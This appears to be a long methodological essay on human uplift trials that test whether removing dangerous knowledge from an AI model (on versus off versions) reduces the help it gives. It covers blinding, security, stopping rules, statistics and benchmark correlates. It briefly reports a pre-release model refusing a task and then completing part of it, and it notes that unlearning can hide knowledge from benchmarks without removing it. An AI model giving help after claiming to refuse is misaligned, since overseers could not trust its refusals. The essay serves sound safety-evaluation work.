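Before random assignment, Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using language models. The self-paced exercises covered prompting, reading documents, dealing with invented answers and using images, but avoided the study's own tasks. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells or an unfamiliar machine is an obvious thing to show a model. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could not export files from Claude and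 the figure covers only OpenAI's and Google's services. Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

People given a model and an afternoon's training won't necessarily use what the model offers. But uploading images may not have been the skill they lacked, since people who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Judging answers and knowing what to ask next may matter more, and counts of images or tokens don't measure either skill.

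Hong and colleagues suggest stronger and more frequent training. Designers of a removal trial could go further and train people to a standard instead of for a fixed time. Participants would repeat a practical test like the one used in screening until they passed. In a long trial, they would then have a refresher every week or two. The training should use a model other than the on and off versions, because someone who practised with the on version might notice the difference if they later received the off version.

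How much training participants need depends on what the trial is for. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people confuse users' current performance with a model and their likely performance a few years after its release. Later performance matters more when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed. A trial with poorly trained participants could find almost no residual uplift from an off version that becomes much more useful as people learn to work with it. If the budget allows only one level of training, it should therefore be a high one, even though the participants will then be more skilled than most novices today.

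### Hiding which version people have

Participants can always tell whether they have a model, so Zhang and colleagues could not blind theirs, and they acknowledged that people's expectations may have biased the results. When a trial compares versions of a model with and without certain knowledge, researchers can keep participants from knowing which version they have. This blinding lets them separate the effect of removing the knowledge from the effect of believing that one has the better model.

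GRAM, the modular method of Roland and colleagues, would make this easy to arrange. Both groups could use the same website, and a server could look up each person's code and switch the virology module on or off. Technical support staff should not see the assignment either, since they might give it away or be more patient with one group.

The consent form can reasonably tell participants that they may receive one of several versions of the model with different knowledge, and that the researchers will explain the differences afterwards. If the form states that one version lacks virology knowledge, curious participants will soon test theirs with virology questions. If it doesn't mention the versions, the researchers are deceiving people about the main purpose of the study. Kelly and colleagues recommend ethics approval and a debriefing for any study that uses deception, and the same precautions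 make sense for a study that only withholds details.

The model's answers are the main threat to blinding. Checks before the trial should have made refusals equal across versions, but a few may still appear, as they did in the long virology task that Zhang and colleagues used. A participant who knows there are several versions will probably take a refusal as a sign of having the weaker one. It is harder to predict whether errors will reveal the version. A confident wrong answer about virology may go unnoticed for days, while a command that fails in a cybersecurity task is visible at once. The on version will also fail often, which makes errors a weaker clue. Designers shouldn't disguise the off version's "I don't know" answers, because they would then be testing a different model from the one they want to evaluate.

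A crossover is harder to blind, since each person uses both versions and can compare them.

Participants who correctly guess that they have the off version might rely more on the search engine, as a real attacker could, or they might stop trying. Giving up would lower the off group's score for a reason unrelated to the model's knowledge, making the removal look more effective than it is. An unsafe off version could then pass the margin.

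### Asking participants to guess

Researchers can test the blinding, as in drug trials, by asking participants which version they think they had. Suppose 100 people used each version. The table shows two ways the off group might answer.

| Group | Guessed "on" | Guessed "off" | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| On version | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| Off version, if the blind held | 43 | 27 | 30 |
| Off version, if the blind failed | 15 | 60 | 25 |

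The test of the blind is the gap between the two groups in the share guessing "on", which is 2 points if the blind held and 30 points if it failed. With groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 points. A general tendency to guess "on" does no harm if it is equally strong in both groups.

The timing of the guess matters because participants also infer their version from how well they did. Someone who solved eight of ten tasks will tend to guess "on", and if the removal works, more such people will be in the on group. A difference between the groups' guesses at the end of the trial may therefore only mean that the on version was more helpful.

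To get around this, researchers can give everyone some control tasks first, then immediately ask them to guess which version they have. The two versions should be equally good at these tasks, so a clear difference between the groups' guesses suggests a difference in style, speed or refusals that the designers ought to have removed. Researchers can ask again after the target tasks, before anyone learns their score, and ask for a reason each time. "It refused twice" points to a fault in the design, whereas "it knew a lot about viruses" describes the capability being tested.

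Designers should first run this test in the pilot, when they can still fix whatever let participants tell the versions apart. If the blind fails in the main trial, they should report it and compare how long the two groups kept working. They shouldn't drop the people who guessed correctly, because the remaining groups would no longer be random.

### Blinding the assessors

Assessors don't have to interact with the model, so it is easier to hide the groups from them. Hong and colleagues gave each participant a random code for samples and a separate nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", for everyday use in the laboratory. Participants kept the code secret and wrote it only on what they submitted. Two couriers who knew the groups collected the samples, but they had no part in designing the study, assessing the results or analysing the data. Samples from both groups were then mixed and processed in batches,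 so that a sample's arrival time didn't reveal its group.

The statistician and analysts did not know which group each participant was in either, and they finished the analysis plan and code before finding out. This mattered because the researchers lowered the threshold for success at virus production after the study ended. If they had known the groups, readers could have suspected them of choosing the threshold that gave the result they wanted.

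Written answers are harder to disguise because text from a model often has a recognisable style. This matters less when comparing the on and off groups, which both have a model, than when comparing either with the search-only group. A fixed answer form with short fields would hide some of the style. Kelly and colleagues also recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the answers and using graders with no other role in the study. Several graders should score the same answers, and the researchers should set a minimum level of agreement in advance (Kelly and colleagues suggest 0.70 on a common scale where 1 is perfect).

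### Ethics review and security

An ethics board approved Hong and colleagues' protocol and all later changes to it. The researchers also consulted an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board, and one of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The researchers state that funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial. In a removal trial, the model's developer has an interest in the result, so its staff could advise such a board but shouldn't vote on publication.

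The tasks can be harmless. Hong and colleagues used human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease, and everyone completed safety training first. Even with harmless tasks, the on version can still do harm if the designers have trained it not to refuse, because a participant can ask it about anything, including things unrelated to the study.

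The on version therefore needs closer control than a hosted commercial model. It should run only on a secure server, with access from study devices during supervised sessions, and participants should not be able to download its weights. With GRAM, the team could store the virology module separately and load it only for those sessions. Researchers should check every participant's identity. A program can monitor the conversations and alert staff to worrying requests, but it should leave the answers unchanged, because blocking them would add a second safeguard to the trial. The same measures should apply to the off version, partly because different security would reveal which version participants have.

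Transcripts from the on group may contain the information that the removal was meant to keep from people. They need encryption, a short list of approved readers and a deletion date. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to deposit data on individual participants in public repositories, which is sensible for scores but not for these transcripts. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed tiered access, which fits better. The public could see the scores and analysis code, while vetted reviewers could read the transcripts on a secure system.

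Kelly and colleagues also suggest offering the control group access to the AI after the study, out of fairness. A removal trial can't offer the version that has the capability, but it could offer a subscription to an ordinary assistant instead.

### Rules for stopping

Kelly and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in advance for pausing or ending data collection, based on measures such as dropout in each group and suspiciously fast answers. Those rules protect the quality of the data. A removal trial also needs safety rules, and its designers might start with these:

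| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The on version's weights or passwords leave the secure system | Stop the trial and start an investigation |
| Someone repeatedly asks for dangerous information unrelated to the tasks | Suspend that person's access and refer the case to the safety team |
| An agent reaches a computer outside the practice network | Stop every agent until the team has found the cause |
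| A laboratory accident occurs | Stop laboratory work until the safety officer allows it to resume |
| Either version gives more dangerous help than the ethics review assumed | Pause both versions and consult the advisory board |

A small safety team that knows the assignments should apply these rules, so that the other researchers can stay blind. When it pauses one version of the model, it should normally pause both, because participants who lose access while others keep it will soon work out why.

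High uplift alone is not a reason to stop a trial early. Nobody in a search-only group suffers by failing a harmless task, whereas drug researchers may end a trial early when a treatment clearly works because patients in the control group are missing out on it. Stopping as soon as the results look dramatic also tends to exaggerate the effect. If the off version is already in public use and early results suggest that it gives people substantial help, the safety team should warn the developer privately while the trial continues.

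## Analysing and reporting the results

Suppose each group in the invented trial had 100 people, and each person attempted one target task. Twenty people succeeded with search only, 24 with the off version and 45 with the on version. The study's users had agreed on a margin of 10 percentage points.

A second trial with different people would give somewhat different numbers, so each difference needs a 95% confidence interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. (Over many repeated trials, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.) For success rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual formula is

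p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The standard error of the residual uplift is √[(0.24 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 100], or 5.85 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is about 11.5 points.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total uplift | 25 points | 12 to 38 |
| Removal effect | 21 points | 8 to 34 |
| Residual uplift | 4 points | −7 to 15 |

The first two intervals lie entirely above zero, so the on version helped people and removal took away some of that help, though the reduction could be as small as 8 points or as large as 34. The off version might have made people perform slightly worse or improved their performance by as much as 15 points.

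The evidence that the removal was specific is weaker than it looks in the earlier table of control tasks. The removal effect was 19 points larger on the target tasks than on the control tasks, but if people's results on the two types of task are unrelated, the interval for that difference runs from just above 0 to 38 points. The interval is narrower if the people who do well on one type also do well on the other.

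### Residual uplift and the margin

To claim that little uplift remains, the researchers need a one-sided 95% upper limit for it:

4 + 1.645 × 5.85 = 13.6 points

This is above the margin of 10, so the off version fails the test. If the true residual were exactly 10 points, a trial of this size would still produce an estimate of 4 or less about 15% of the time. The search group had 20 successes, and the trial would have passed only if the off group had no more than that. With a margin of 5 points, the limit would have been 16, so the off group would have had to do worse than the search group.

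An ordinary test of the off version against search gives a p-value of about 0.5, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant difference", but this is almost no evidence of safety. Suppose that in a smaller trial, 4 of 20 people succeed with search and 9 of 20 succeed with the complete on version. The on version raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval is −3 to 53 points, so this difference is also "not significant". A developer can make that result more likely by recruiting fewer people.

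Gupta and colleagues set a rule in advance for finding what they call material uplift. The gain must be at least 10% of the scale and statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It must meet these conditions both for people who write a plan with the model from the start and for people who use the model to revise a plan they already have. The rule is a sensible way to confirm uplift, but their statement that the biological and nuclear results "showed no material uplift" is easy to misread as evidence that there was little uplift. The off version in the invented trial would also show no material uplift under this rule, although its residual could be 15 points.

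The most worrying error in a removal trial is concluding that an unsafe model is safe. If the researchers applied Kelly and colleagues' recommended 0.5% threshold to the claim that a model is safe, the upper limit would rise to about 19 points.

Some decision-makers may prefer a probability. If the researchers start with no view about the size of the residual, the same data give about an 85% probability that it is below 10 points. That may be enough for a release with other safeguards in place, but a committee should decide what probability it requires before it sees the result.

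### The share of uplift removed

The share removed, 84% in the example, is the figure most likely to appear in a headline, and it is the least precise of the four. To estimate its uncertainty, researchers can use resampling, also called bootstrapping:

1. Draw 100 people at random from the 100 in the search group, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the off and on groups.
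2. Calculate the three success rates and the share from these new groups.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the shares.

In the example, the remaining range is roughly 40% to 140%. A developer who advertised only that removal eliminated 84% of the uplift would be leaving out how uncertain that figure is. If each person attempted several tasks, the researchers should draw people rather than individual results, and keep all of a person's results together, because one person's results tend to be similar.

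When total uplift is small, a few successes can change the share a lot. Suppose 20 people succeed with search, 21 with the off version and 25 with the on version, which gives a share of 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. With 21 successes in the on group the share would be 0%, with 20 it would be undefined, and with 19 it would be 200%. In the main example, six fewer successes in the on group would only lower the share from 84% to 79%. Resampling makes the problem visible, because about a fifth of the resamples in the small-uplift example have a total uplift of zero or less.

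### A model for a crossover

In a crossover, each person contributes several related results, so the formula for separate groups no longer applies. A standard model for a numerical score adds up separate effects:

score = starting level + condition + session + task set + person + chance

The starting level is the average score with search only, in the first session, on the first task set. Suppose it is 50. The on version adds 12 points, the second session adds 3 because of practice, and the second task set subtracts 4 because it is harder. The participant is 6 points better than average. The predicted score is then 50 + 12 + 3 − 4 + 6 = 67. If the participant scores 70, the other 3 points are due to chance.

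With the effect of search set at zero, the other condition effects measure uplift over search. If the off version adds 2 points and the on version adds 12, residual uplift is 2, total uplift is 12, and the removal effect is the difference, 10. The statistical model has no term for carry-over, so the researchers still have to allow for the largest plausible carry-over.

Zhang and colleagues used mixed models, which treat people as random draws from a larger population, to compare features of participants' responses with and without AI. The models included effects for the person and the question. Software sometimes cannot find a stable solution for such models, and Zhang and colleagues had simpler methods to fall back on. A removal trial should list its fallbacks in advance, or the researchers could keep trying models until one gives a convenient answer.

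For tasks that people either pass or fail, the same effects add up on the scale of log odds (the logarithm of the odds). The margin is in percentage points, so the researchers then need to convert the result back to that scale. They can use the model to predict each participant's chance of success under each of the three conditions, then average the predictions for each condition. The conversion matters because multiplying the odds by 1.26 raises a success rate of 20% by 4 points but a rate of 50% by nearly 6.

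### People who leave or break the rules

The main analysis should count all participants in the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two people in the model group withdrew within 48 hours without using a model, and the researchers still counted them in that group. Removing such people would undo the random assignment, because those who stay may be more motivated or more able than those who leave.

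This analysis gives a cautious estimate of the removal effect. If some people in the off group get hold of a better model, or some in the on group never open theirs, the two groups become more alike and the estimated effect shrinks. The estimate of residual uplift can shrink in the same way, but there the error can let an unsafe model pass. Suppose the true success rates are 20% with search and 32% with the off version, so the residual uplift is 12 points. If a tenth of the search group secretly uses a chatbot as good as the on version, that group's rate rises to 22.5%, and the estimated residual drops to 9.5 points, just under the margin.

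Kelly and colleagues recommend a second analysis that estimates the effect on people who followed their assignment. In the simplest case, nobody in the search group uses a model and 80% of the off group uses the off version. A residual of 4 points for the whole group then becomes 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points among those who used it, and the upper limit rises from 13.6 to 17. This calculation assumes that assignment to the off group has no effect on people who don't use the model. It also requires a definition of use, and Kelly and colleagues' example is using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. To support a claim of safety, the upper limits from both analyses should be below the margin.

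Dropout can be just as misleading. Hong and colleagues counted people who left early as not having succeeded. This did little to distort the comparison because almost equal numbers left or missed too many sessions (12 in the internet group and 13 in the model group). In a removal trial, frustrated people might leave the off group more often. Suppose each group has 100 members, 20 leave the off group and 5 leave the search group, and the successes are still 24 and 20 respectively. Counting everyone who left as a failure gives a residual of 4 points, while excluding them gives 9. If 7 of the 20 and none of the 5 would have succeeded had they stayed, the estimate would be 11.

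When participants stop using the model, the best solution is to pay them to attempt the task anyway. If that fails, the researchers should calculate and publish how many successes among the missing results would change the conclusion.

Crossover trials are especially vulnerable to dropout because participants have to come back. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 68 people were due to work once with AI and once without it, 28 days apart, but 17 missed the second session and the study analysed only the 51 who completed both. A long gap may reduce what people remember from the first session, but it can also lead a quarter of them to drop out. A mixed model can still use the first-session results of people who don't return.

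### Several outcomes

A trial with 20 outcomes and no real differences has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the 5% level, if the outcomes are unrelated. Kelly and colleagues therefore want a single main outcome, chosen before the trial begins. A removal trial can use that outcome to test three claims in a fixed order:

1. People do better with the on version than with search.
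2. People do better with the on version than with the off version.
3. Residual uplift is below the margin.

The researchers test the claims in order and stop at the first one that fails. Each test can use the full 5% threshold because the researchers may make a later claim only if all the earlier ones have passed. The invented trial passes the first two tests and fails the third.

Corrections for multiple tests guard against false claims of uplift, but a Bonferroni correction to the comparison of the off version with search also makes residual uplift harder to detect. It is safer to require residual uplift to be below the margin on every important outcome. This rule needs no correction, because an unsafe version would pass only if it met the margin by chance on the outcome where it is unsafe. A rule that required a pass on only one of five outcomes would need a correction, and it would be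 a bad rule because a version could pass despite failing on the other four.

For exploratory results, Zhang and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. It is better suited to testing a long list of possible explanations than to deciding whether to release a model.

### Time to success and ordered steps

An analysis of speed has to include people who never finish. Suppose three people in each group have up to eight hours. In the off group, two finish after 2 and 4 hours and the third never does. In the on group, they finish after 2, 4 and 7 hours. Among finishers, the off group looks faster, with an average of 3 hours against 4.3, even though the on version helped one more person succeed. Counting the unfinished attempt as eight hours raises the off group's average to 4.7 hours, which correctly makes the on group faster.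 Statisticians call this measure restricted mean survival time, and Hong and colleagues used it to compare how soon people succeeded.

The analysis also needs an assumption about people who leave before the time limit. Hong and colleagues included them in the time analysis until they left, which in effect assumes they would otherwise have progressed like those who stayed.

For tasks with ordered steps, one study estimated how much having a model raised the odds of getting further, using a single odds ratio for each task. This uses much more of the data than a final pass or fail, but it assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every step, which may not hold when a capability has been removed. If the missing knowledge matters only for choosing materials, the group whose model lacks it will fall behind at that step and perhaps nowhere else. The report should therefore also include a simple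 chart of how many people in each group reached each step.

### Pooling across tasks

When each task has few successes, a hierarchical model can combine them. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related but not identical, and moves each task's estimate towards the average:

pooled estimate = w × task's own estimate + (1 − w) × average across tasks

The weight w is close to 1 when a task has plenty of data or the tasks differ widely, and close to 0 when the task has little data and the tasks are similar. Hong and colleagues used such a model for their pooled estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement. In the core sequence, the success rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the statistical model's estimate of this ratio was 1.32 because the results from the other tasks raised it.

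Pooling results across tasks is useful for estimating the typical effect of removal but risky for judging safety, because the one task on which the off version still helps may be the one that matters. If residual uplift is 16 points on that task and 2 on average, weighting the two figures equally gives a pooled estimate of 9 for the task, which is below the margin. The researchers should publish each task's own estimate next to the pooled one, and choose the statistical model before they know which one makes the off version look better.

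### What to fix in advance and what to publish

In 2026, Kelly and colleagues set out 33 guidelines for trials of AI with human participants, grouped under five concerns: whether the trial measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, who the result applies to, whether the statistics support the claim, and whether others can check the work. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. They wrote the guidelines mainly for trials that look for an effect, and only briefly mention testing whether an effect is negligible. The table adapts the guidelines to a removal trial.

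| Subject | Fix before anyone sees results by group | Publish afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The two versions | Digital fingerprints of both sets of weights; how removal should reduce help, and how it might fail to | Results of the checks on both versions, including refusals |
| Claims | Main outcome, margin, thresholds and order of tests | Successes and group size for every task, with intervals and exact p-values |
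| Participants | Rules for exclusion, dropout and forbidden tools | Numbers from screening to analysis, and reasons for leaving, by group |
| Scoring | Answer keys and grading rules | Agreement between graders, and whether the blinding held |
| Analysis | Working code, planned subgroups and fallback methods | The code, every change of plan with its date and reason, and results from other reasonable methods |
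| Harms | Events that staff must record | All such events, by group |
| Interests | Who controls the design and publication | Funding, free access to models and other ties to the developer |

The title should also name the design, the participants and the comparison.

Researchers can have good reasons to change a registered analysis plan. Hong and colleagues first registered a test that relies on the same approximation as the formula at the start of this section. That approximation works badly when only a handful of people succeed, so they switched to an exact test and registered the change before they knew who was in which group. They assigned people to groups using random numbers that a public service published at times they had named in advance, so anyone can check the assignment and nobody could have repeated it until the groups looked favourable.

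Publishing the code is worth the effort. Kelly and colleagues cite research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code. They also cite a large project in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same general conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numerical results. If the residual is 4 points and the margin is 10, a modest change in the estimate could reverse the decision.

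### What researchers may withhold

The researchers can reasonably withhold from the public any details that could help an attacker. The published report should state what each omission prevents readers from judging.

| Withheld detail | What readers cannot judge | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target tasks | Whether the tasks needed the removed knowledge | Publish the control tasks and one harmless target task; have outside specialists rate the rest |
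| Conversations with the models | Whether help came from the model or from a pasted web page | Publish counts of refusals, searches and pasted passages |
| The step on which the off version still helped | Whether the remaining help removes a serious obstacle to an attack | Publish how many steps exceeded the margin; tell the developer and the government which |
| Name or weights of the model | Whether the result applies to a released product | Publish the digital fingerprint, so that an auditor can match it later |

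Gupta and colleagues describe the model they tested only as a pre-release frontier model, so readers cannot easily connect the results to a particular product.

The developer has no security reason to withhold the group sizes, the number of successes, the margin, the dates or the tools that the search group had. None of these would help anyone make a weapon, and outsiders cannot check the main claim without them. If the developer refuses to publish them, readers should treat the result as the developer's opinion.

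Vetted reviewers can rerun the code on the secret data and confirm the figures, but this doesn't show that another team would get the same result with new participants. Kelly and colleagues argue that researchers should make weaker claims when others can check less of their work. A developer that keeps its tasks and model secret can report what happened in its trial, but should not claim that the removal method works in general.

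### Permitted conclusions

In the table below, "above zero" means the whole 95% interval is above zero, and "below the margin" means the one-sided upper limit is below the margin. Every conclusion applies only to the people, tasks, tools and versions in the trial.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Total uplift and removal effect above zero; residual below the margin; little change on control tasks | Removal reduced the help people got, and the remaining uplift is acceptable |
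| Total uplift and removal effect above zero; upper limit for the residual above the margin, but lower limit below it (the invented trial) | Removal reduced the help people got, but the trial cannot say whether it did so enough |
| Total uplift and removal effect above zero; whole interval for the residual above the margin | Removal reduced the help people got, but too much remains |
| Total uplift above zero; interval for the removal effect includes zero | The trial has not shown that removal reduced help; the interval shows how large a reduction it could have missed |
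| Interval for total uplift includes zero; residual below the margin | The off version added little here, but removal gets no credit, and the trial may have been unable to detect uplift |
| Interval for total uplift includes zero; upper limit for the residual above the margin | The trial supports no conclusion about removal or safety |
| Removal effect above zero, with a similar drop on control tasks | The off version is weaker in general; the residual estimate still holds |
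| Whole interval for the residual below zero | The off version misled people on these tasks; attackers who ignore it can still do as well as with search |

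## Measuring correlates when a trial is not possible

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four leading models while it ran. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, gives both figures in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial took four people more than a year, but a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Most models will therefore be released without a trial, and the best available evidence will be a correlate of uplift, a cheaper measurement that might predict a trial's result.

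Righetti thinks that people who can run such trials are scarcer than money. Good benchmarks are expensive too. He puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), while O’Brien and colleagues say WMDP cost over $200,000. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but Righetti points out that models beat most benchmarks within months. After that, a benchmark can't show that a model is weaker than an expert. It can still be useful for testing removal, because if the on version has mastered the benchmark, a lower score from the off version can show that capability has fallen.

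He proposes an in-depth trial about every six months, perhaps of several models at once, to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. To test capability removal, people would work with the on and off versions of a model, and researchers would run the benchmarks on both. If the benchmarks predicted the human results well, developers could rely on them for new pairs until the next trial.

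Righetti limits the proposal to decisions that a developer can at least partly reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model after a bad result, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The proposal also fails if the wait is too long or too much harm could happen in the meantime.

Developers already rely heavily on benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

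### Prediction loss

Prediction loss is the correlate furthest from human performance. Researchers compare the two versions' loss on unseen text about the removed subject, often expressing the difference as a Compute Ratio. This comparison works even for models too small to answer questions. Roland and colleagues call loss a strong predictor of performance on real tasks, though they acknowledge it may not give a complete picture. The research they cite is mainly about ordinary models, which get better at most things together as they grow, so it may not apply to a model that has had one subject removed.

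An average loss can also hide a large increase on the few tokens that matter. Suppose a protocol of 1,000 tokens contains ten that a novice could not guess, such as a temperature and a waiting time. If removal raises the loss by 3 on each of those ten and on no others, the average rises by only 0.03, although anyone following the off version's protocol would fail. Researchers should therefore report the loss on subject-specific tokens separately.

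In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared loss with two other correlates on the same models. They removed medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by filtering individual tokens from the training text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. When they filtered out whole documents instead, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about a 30th of the compute. They thought loss favoured the form of their method that stops the model from learning to predict the filtered tokens, so they also trained the largest models to answer questions.

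The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable drop in other subjects. On common health questions requiring written answers, a language model judge rated the token-filtered models' answers a quarter as relevant and coherent as the ordinary model's, and a tenth as correct. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect. Medical ability fell on all three tests, but a 7,000-fold difference in computing corresponded to a tenfold difference in correct answers. The size of the difference for a person using the model is unknown.

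### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice test such as WMDP measures whether a model can recognise the right answer. The on-off gap is the difference between the on and off versions' scores, but guessing alone gives 25% when there are four options. Once the off version scores 25%, the test can't show whether a more thorough removal would take away more. Rathi and Radford's exams had this problem. Both kinds of filtering left the models near chance, although their written answers still showed a difference between the two kinds.

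The format of the questions can change which removal method looks best. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on WMDP's biology questions with the options visible, and also in a "cloze" format, which hides the list of options and measures which answer the model gives the highest probability. Data filtering did best in the cloze format, bringing the score down to chance, but circuit breaking did better with the options visible. Attacks on the filtered models' internal activity were surprisingly effective with the options visible but failed in the cloze format. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for picking an option.

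A score can also fall to chance without any knowledge leaving the model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves all of its weights unchanged. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the score on MMLU, the broad academic test, fell by less than a point. Someone who saw only those scores would think the knowledge had been cleanly removed.

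Questions can be badly designed as well. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), a paper on biology benchmarks, notes that models can solve many benchmarks without the evidence the questions are meant to test, and that a final score doesn't distinguish answers the model derived from answers it remembered. It proposes withdrawing or reversing the evidence to see whether the answer changes. Researchers could adapt this for an off version by giving it a passage in which the key fact is wrong. If the model still gives the true answer, it probably still has the knowledge.

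### Troubleshooting questions

Troubleshooting questions are closer to the help a person would ask a model for. The VCT, from SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, has 322 questions about practical virology, many of them about experiments that have gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a format in which the test-taker must mark every correct statement in a list of 4 to 10. Random guessing on four statements succeeds once in 16 attempts on average, so scores can fall further than on WMDP.

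SecureBio's tests could give a removal study both target and control questions. The VCT covers virology methods and leaves out general molecular biology, which has its own test in the same style. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that the OpenAI model scored about 54% on the VCT and 60% on the molecular biology test, so both scores could fall a long way. If deleting a virology module lowered the VCT score to 20% and left the molecular biology score at 60%, the removal would look specific to virology. The removal studies described so far have not made this comparison.

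Refusals can hide the effect of a removal. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, yet did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. Suppose the on version can answer 60% of the questions correctly but refuses a third of them at random, while the off version can answer 40% and refuses none. If researchers count refusals as wrong, both score 40%, and the removal seems to have had no effect. Researchers should also compare the two versions on the questions both answered, although this may leave out the most hazardous ones. A refusal also doesn't always mean that the model gave no help. SecureBio saw a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refuse a task and then complete part or all of it.

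The bigger weakness of troubleshooting questions is that they already describe the problem, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and know which details to give the model. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but models of that generation made little difference to how many novices finished the laboratory trial's core tasks.

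### Graded plans and agents

Researchers can grade a written plan for the whole task instead of answers to separate questions. In the virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biologists with PhD-level training write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The scoring guide had 96 points and 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. A removal study could give plans from both versions to graders who don't know which version each plan came from. If the removal was specific, the off version's extra failures should occur mainly in the steps that need the removed knowledge.

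Running the task without human participants is much cheaper. Anthropic also had agents do the task alone, and their five protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the 12 people using the same model. The agents' plans all fell within the better half of the human range. The samples are small, so the match may be luck, but it is a good reason to include agent runs in every human trial. Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect plan would leave a large gap, because carrying it out in the laboratory is difficult for experts too.

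Asking experts how much a model helped them is a weaker substitute for a trial. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in areas they knew least about. One warned that this may be because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. An expert from a neighbouring field could easily overrate an off version for the same reason.

On computer tasks, an agent can produce the finished result, so its success rate directly measures one kind of attack. The on-off gap is the difference between the two versions' success rates with the same software and budget. This gap can be too small if both versions fail because of trivial mistakes. On SecureBio's agent tasks, for example, the pre-release GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted Python code with indentation errors, which a person with some programming experience would soon fix.

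The gap can also be too small because the tasks are too easy. Sperisen and colleagues, whose agents solved all of RAND's capture-the-flag challenges, think such challenges may be approaching saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to tell them apart. They expect simulated networks of passive machines may soon follow. They suggest adding defenders who can detect and respond to the attack, but these tests are much harder to build, and the results would depend on how good the defenders are.

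The biology tests differ in how much room they leave for higher scores. Mythos Preview scored 0.94 out of 1 on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, which is nearly the maximum, and 0.81 on another. On WMDP's biology questions, an ordinary Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% in experiments by Jin and colleagues. Scores on the VCT are still far from 100%, although GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on it. On LAB-Bench, models alone averaged 60.5% in a study by Zhang and colleagues, but those were 2025 models, and participants found the full text of some questions online.

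A high score for the on version is less of a problem when testing removal than when comparing new models. If the on version scores 98% and the off version 40%, the test still shows a clear difference. The test fails if the off version scores 95%, because the questions may be too easy for both versions, which could still differ on harder ones.

### Short human trials and partial progress

A short trial on computer tasks includes human participants, unlike the cheaper correlates. Participants might spend an afternoon diagnosing failed experiments with the on version, the off version or search alone. Recording their best guesses at regular intervals, as Zhang and colleagues did, would show how each group's score changes over time. If the off group took three hours to reach the score the on group reached in one, people would be making up for the removed knowledge, and a trial that stopped after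 an hour would exaggerate the removal effect.

The result may still not carry over to physical work, just as the large uplift that Zhang and colleagues found on computer tasks did not appear in the laboratory. Removing a capability could greatly lower people's scores on written problems but make no difference in a laboratory where hardly anyone can do the work.

Partial progress is the closest correlate to a full laboratory trial. Researchers record how far people get instead of waiting for them to finish, so they could stop after two or three weeks. But early progress can be misleading. If Hong and colleagues had stopped at the first request for cloning materials, they would have counted the model group's earlier requests as uplift, even though that group was no quicker to request the right materials. Stopping early would also miss any effect of capability removal that appears only at a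 late step.

### What makes a correlate valid

For a removal trial, a correlate is valid if its on-off gap predicts the removal effect in people, including for models and tasks that researchers did not use to work out the relationship. This is much harder to show than that models with higher scores help people more. Almost any benchmark could meet that lower standard, because general ability raises most scores together. Righetti notes in the METR post that many benchmark scores seem highly correlated, even across different subjects.

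An invented example shows the problem:

| Model | Virology test | History test | People's success at virology tasks |
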